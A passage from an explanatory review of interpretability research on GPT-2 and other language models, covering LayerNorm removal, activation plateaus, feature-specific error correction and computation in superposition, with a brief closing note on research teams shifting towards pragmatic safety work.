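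**Confidence neurons** stopped working altogether. These neurons in the last MLP write large vectors that have little direct effect on the logits but increase σ, so the final LN shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less certain. Component B in the example behaves like this. With only two possible answers, it lowers the probability of "Mary" from 99.3% to 95.3% without favouring "John".

A reader of Heimersheim's 2024 forum post on the method had expected such neurons to disappear without the final LN, and asked whether the model would still regulate its confidence. The neurons remained, with much the same weights, but lost their effect. Replacing the top three with their average values lowered entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by over 3% in the original GPT-2 medium but did not change it in the LN-free version.

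The LN-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the extra zero is evidently a typo.) In GPT-2 XL, the error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

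Losing the confidence neurons only partly explains how the LN-free model differs from the GPT-2 small control. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the control's top three, its entropy fell to match the LN-free model's, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole original gap.

### Does LayerNorm play a substantial role?

The abstract of the July 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, Baroni and colleagues had weakened this in a workshop version to the claim that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, further limits the claim to "these models".

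The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Longer fine-tuning did not close the loss gap, which suggests that LN gives a small but lasting benefit. The original GPT-2 also relies on LN, because it stops working when every σ is frozen. Fine-tuning shows that the other weights can adapt within a few hundred steps. Heimersheim took this as a good sign that freezing σ during an analysis hides no important behaviour. That may be true of the model's overall behaviour, but the 49% error in direct logit attribution shows that freezing σ can mislead people about individual components.

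In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) find that the final LN controls the scale of the model's outputs. Let h be the last residual stream vector. With the final LN in place, doubling h also doubles σ, so the logits stay the same and the model cannot lower its loss by making h longer. Without it, doubling h doubles every logit. If the correct token's logit is 1 higher than that of its only rival, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. Doubling h increases the gap to 2 and reduces the loss to 0.13, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

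More generally, the three Stanford researchers prove that if the right token has probability p and leads every other logit by at least m > 0, then

∇L · h ≤ −(1 − p)m < 0

where L is the loss. A small training step therefore makes h longer. When the model ranks a wrong token first, the pressure usually goes the other way, so the proof alone doesn't show that logits will keep growing. But they did grow rapidly in small models that the researchers trained without a final normalisation.

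Their remedy is another auxiliary loss, λ(σ − s)², where s is a fixed target measured before removal begins. The 2025 method instead uses the current average as its target, which makes the tokens' norms more alike but lets them all grow together. This could help explain why the LN-free models are overconfident. It remains a hypothesis because Kanavalau and colleagues report losses for their GPT-2 models but no calibration figures. In April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

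The Stanford method, TaperNorm, also removes LN differently. Each layer computes a blend of

g · (LN output) + (1 − g) · (x − μ, scaled by learned constants)

plus the usual bias β, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in all layers at once. Heimersheim had briefly explored a gradual fade like this in 2024 and suggested it for future work. The fully LN-free GPT-2 XL made this way has a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. That is worse than the control's 2.47 but nowhere near 130, so the extreme failures are not an inevitable result of removing LN. In GPT-2 Large, the loss gap on OpenWebText vanished (2.623 against 2.624 for the control), while in the other three sizes a gap of 0.03 to 0.06 remained. Part of the penalty therefore seems to depend on the removal procedure.

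Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to keep the final LN and remove only the others, which is more stable. Keeping it is a drawback for interpretability, because the final LN is what makes direct logit attribution inexact.

### Transfer to the original and to newer models

An LN-free model can stand in for the original GPT-2 only if the two work alike. Baroni and colleagues call the models' internals similar but advise caution. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching on the John and Mary prompts gave very similar results with and without LN, which is modest evidence that information moves through the two models in similar ways. Findings about confidence or first-token norms would not carry over. Fine-tuning itself also caused some differences, since it weakened the confidence neurons even in the control. Anyone who finds a circuit in an LN-free model should therefore test it by patching the original.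 Heimersheim also argues that fully understanding any capable language model would be a major success, even if the findings did not transfer.

Somani (2026) applied this idea in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removing all 25 LNs from a model the size of GPT-2 small whose attention and MLPs use simpler functions than usual. The loss rose by only 0.0087, although the LN-free version also had 5,000 extra training steps. Somani then replaced some attention heads with short programs and used an automated solver to check a circuit that closes quotation marks. The solver confirmed that the circuit chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to the final residual stream would not alter the choice. Without LN, the second check only requires comparing the gap between two logits with a fixed bound. The guarantee applies to the rebuilt model on those prompts,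 not to GPT-2 itself.

There is much less evidence for newer models. The 2025 team began work on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, but ran out of time. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Kanavalau and colleagues removed it from models of up to 30 million parameters that they trained on simple children's stories. They warn that these experiments do not show how the method would perform with the very large outlier activations in modern language models. The three Pile sequences that broke GPT-2 XL suggest that such outliers could be a serious problem, because a constant divisor does not adjust to their size.

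## Testing for features by perturbing a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a dataset of activations, so it may include a direction because a concept is common in the text, even if the model never computes with that direction. This concern was one reason Heimersheim began his perturbation experiments in 2024. The strength of the later layers' response to a perturbation depends mainly on the network's weights, so these experiments need very little data.

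### Why a network might need error correction

The predictions behind these experiments come from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. Their main example takes m features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once, and computes the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and have it compute

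ReLU(number of connected features that are on − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron therefore responds only if at least two of its features are on. To read off "A and B", one averages the neurons connected to both. The number of neurons this requires grows more slowly than m.

This method causes interference. Suppose A and C are on, B is off, and 2 of the 40 neurons connected to both A and B are also connected to C. Those two neurons each output 1, so the average is 0.05 when it should be 0. This error is tolerable in one layer, but it may grow exponentially as later layers compute with it. Hänni and colleagues therefore add error-correction layers, which shrink the interference before each new computation.

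If language models do something similar, each real activation should lie on an **activation plateau**, a region where small changes barely affect the output. A random push spreads over thousands of features and changes each one slightly, so the network can correct it. A push along a single feature's direction should affect the output at a smaller size.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt SAEs. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read off the ANDs of all pairs even from a wide, randomly initialised layer, where no later computation uses them. Finding a concept in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

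### The first GPT-2 experiments

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested both predictions in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim rotated vectors without changing their length and patched them into an early layer at the last token of ten-token texts. When he started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations had no such plateau. He warned that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural inputs.

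He also found that pushing a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random vector. The difference between two real activations should consist of a few hundred features, so he used it as a "poor man's" feature direction. By September, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, had found a flaw in this comparison. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to y gives

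x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

so the push also erases part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim replaced y − x with the difference between two unrelated activations and averaged the results over about 2 million tokens. Real differences now had barely more effect than random ones with matching covariance. Heimersheim added a note to the July post saying that he had become less confident in the sensitive-directions result. The plateau result is less exposed to this problem, since it compares different starting points under the same kind of push.

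SAE directions had more effect than uniformly random ones, but whether they beat the new baseline depended on the SAE. Directions from SAEs that use fewer features per token had more effect. Directions from end-to-end SAEs had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output and so should find the features that matter most for its predictions.

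### Stable regions and synthetic activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. Let A and B be the residual stream vectors after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts, and let F give the resulting vector after the last layer. They measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

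at 50 values of α from 0 to 1. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. It rose almost steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they took as a sign that similar prompts share a region. These curves show d(α)/d(1), so they give the shape of the change but not its size.

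Among OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger models showed a sharper jump on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In OLMo models, the curve was nearly straight before training and sharpened during training. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the regions, although training could produce them for reasons other than error correction. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma "a notable exception". The 2026 experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not apply to all Gemma models.

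Most of the same team then tested whether SAE directions are enough to build a realistic activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed real activations towards 1,000 targets of each type, in up to 100 equal steps, and recorded when the output changed fastest:

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
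| Real activation | 41.1 |
| SAE directions matched for frequency and for similarity to the strongest direction | 43.5 |
| SAE directions matched for frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random vector | 52.5 |

The relations between SAE directions therefore matter, so a real activation is more than an arbitrary "bag" of them. However, part of the gap between the two synthetic types arose because the frequency-only targets were farther away. When Giglemiani and colleagues used synthetic activations as starting points, even the better type had weaker plateaus than real activations. Matching frequency and similarity evidently misses something that contributes to the network's robustness.

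### Feature-specific error correction

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to sensitive directions, this time testing contrastive directions. A **contrastive direction** is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In preliminary tests on three models, pushing activations from English towards Mandarin left the plateau at much smaller angles than pushing them in random directions. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the response peaked at a rotation of about 20 degrees, where about 80% of the tokens the model wrote were Mandarin.

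High sensitivity alone doesn't make a direction a feature. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore test whether a model is more sensitive to two candidate directions than to mixtures of them. Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B:

1. Take the layer-2 activation at the last token of a five-token web text.
2. Rotate it towards the first candidate without changing its length, and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. Take the median over 30 texts.
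3. Find the angle at which this response crosses a threshold, set at half the maximum response to the less responsive candidate.
4. Repeat with the second candidate and with mixtures, cos φ times the first direction plus sin φ times the second.

Before rotating, they remove any part of a candidate that is parallel to the activation, which avoids the flaw in the 2024 comparison. If the candidates cross the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂, and a mixture crosses it at α, they fit the exponent p in

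(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

When p = 2, mixtures cross the threshold at the same rescaled size as the pure directions, so neither candidate direction is special to the model. When p is above 2, mixtures need a larger perturbation to cross the threshold.

The exponent describes how to measure the size of a perturbation. If v₁ and v₂ are its components along two equally sensitive features, its effective size is

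(|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p)^(1/p)

A push of length 1 along one feature has size 1 at any p. Splitting it evenly between two features makes each component 1/√2, so the size becomes 2^(1/p − 1/2). This is 1 at p = 2. At p = 2.3, the approximate value of p that Heimersheim quotes for the main result, it is 0.96, so the mixed push must be about 5% longer to have the same effect. If each direction alone crossed the threshold at 20 degrees, an even mixture would cross it at about 21 degrees.

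The last column below applies the same calculation to the median exponents:

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE, most active | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
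| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The interval for MELBO directions almost reaches 2, so that result is weaker than the other two. The random differences are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them the same way as the contrastive directions but from unrelated texts.

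The effect is small but consistent. The contrastive result came from 318 pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth, gender, natural languages and programming languages. It held in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all variations in model, layer, metric and threshold.

The SAE result seems to contradict the preliminary tests because the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one compared how large a push each direction needed to have an effect. The later one rescaled each direction by its own sensitivity, so a direction that needs a large push can still have an exponent above 2. It also used the 33 SAE directions that were most active over 10,000 texts, which may be unusually good candidates.

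An exponent of 2 would be a problem for the theory, because the response would then depend on a matrix with no more non-zero eigenvalues than the residual stream has dimensions. Such a matrix cannot single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires. An exponent above 2 avoids this problem, but it doesn't prove that the network corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect some other learned robustness. Real activations might also lie on a curved surface, with later layers pulling small deviations back onto it.

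They argue that the true features would probably have an exponent above 2.3, because contrastive directions only approximate them. When they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a toy error-correcting network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. These results make the argument plausible, but the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and they put little weight on its exact values.

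Heimersheim reports that searching for directions with the highest exponent produces pathological ones, so the metric is "not Goodhart-proof", meaning it stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. For now, an exponent above 2 can still support a candidate feature found by another method.

### Can training produce computation in superposition?

The parameter decomposition paper that Heimersheim co-wrote in 2025 introduced a toy model called compressed computation. The model seemed to show computation in superposition directly, because it appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its inputs are mostly zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. Ignoring a function adds an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 should have a loss of 0.083, but the trained model had a lower loss.

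Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared at a 2025 workshop, traced this advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Heimersheim was again a co-author. The model's noisy residual stream had changed the task from ReLU(x) to

ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes other inputs into each target. The advantage grew with M, up to a point, and disappeared when they set M to zero.

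In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed M and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ordinary training favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so training on them favours computing both imperfectly.

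The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. A network that ignored half of them had a loss about 28 times as high. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. Moving one function's pattern of activity onto another's neurons made the network output the second function every time.

This resembles the random codes that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. The result shows that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with an unusual loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, so they may not learn the same solution. The network also has only one hidden layer, so it can't show whether error correction would develop between layers.

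### Activation space, neurons and scaling

A commenter doubted that true features lie in activation space. Heimersheim's reply applies to the perturbation test, which depends little on a dataset because it can start from any ordinary text. But the test still assumes that a feature is a direction with the same meaning throughout activation space. The curved-surface explanation of plateaus would challenge that assumption, so the reply only partly answers the objection. The commenter also suggested studying how structure develops during training, because a finished network may contain remnants that no longer serve a purpose. Heimersheim would like researchers to pursue both approaches in parallel.

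He and Nick Cammarata also disagree about whether neurons are a good enough unit for understanding language models. Heimersheim expects models to spread computations across several neurons, and he worries that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. In the toy network, for example, a neuron that serves ten functions could appear to serve only one if researchers studied only its strongest activations. Cammarata argues in his essay that weaker activations matter less. Heimersheim said he might change his mind after seeing the technical paper.

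His argument that unsupervised methods should keep working on larger models with non-human concepts depends on mathematical assumptions about networks. One is that a model is more sensitive to a feature's direction than to nearby directions. The evidence so far is a weak test of the argument, because the highest exponents come from contrastive directions, which researchers built from concepts they had chosen, and the attempt to find features by maximising the exponent failed.

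Other interpretability researchers have moved towards nearer-term goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his team's turn to work that it can test on safety problems in current models. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that can be useful sooner. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to achieve, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

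Heimersheim is open to practical work, and he offered his 2026 Pivotal applicants projects in either "fundamental or pragmatic interpretability". His own shortcut also avoids the need to explain every circuit. But it still requires a list of active features that researchers have theoretical reasons to consider complete, and the perturbation experiments have not yet produced one.
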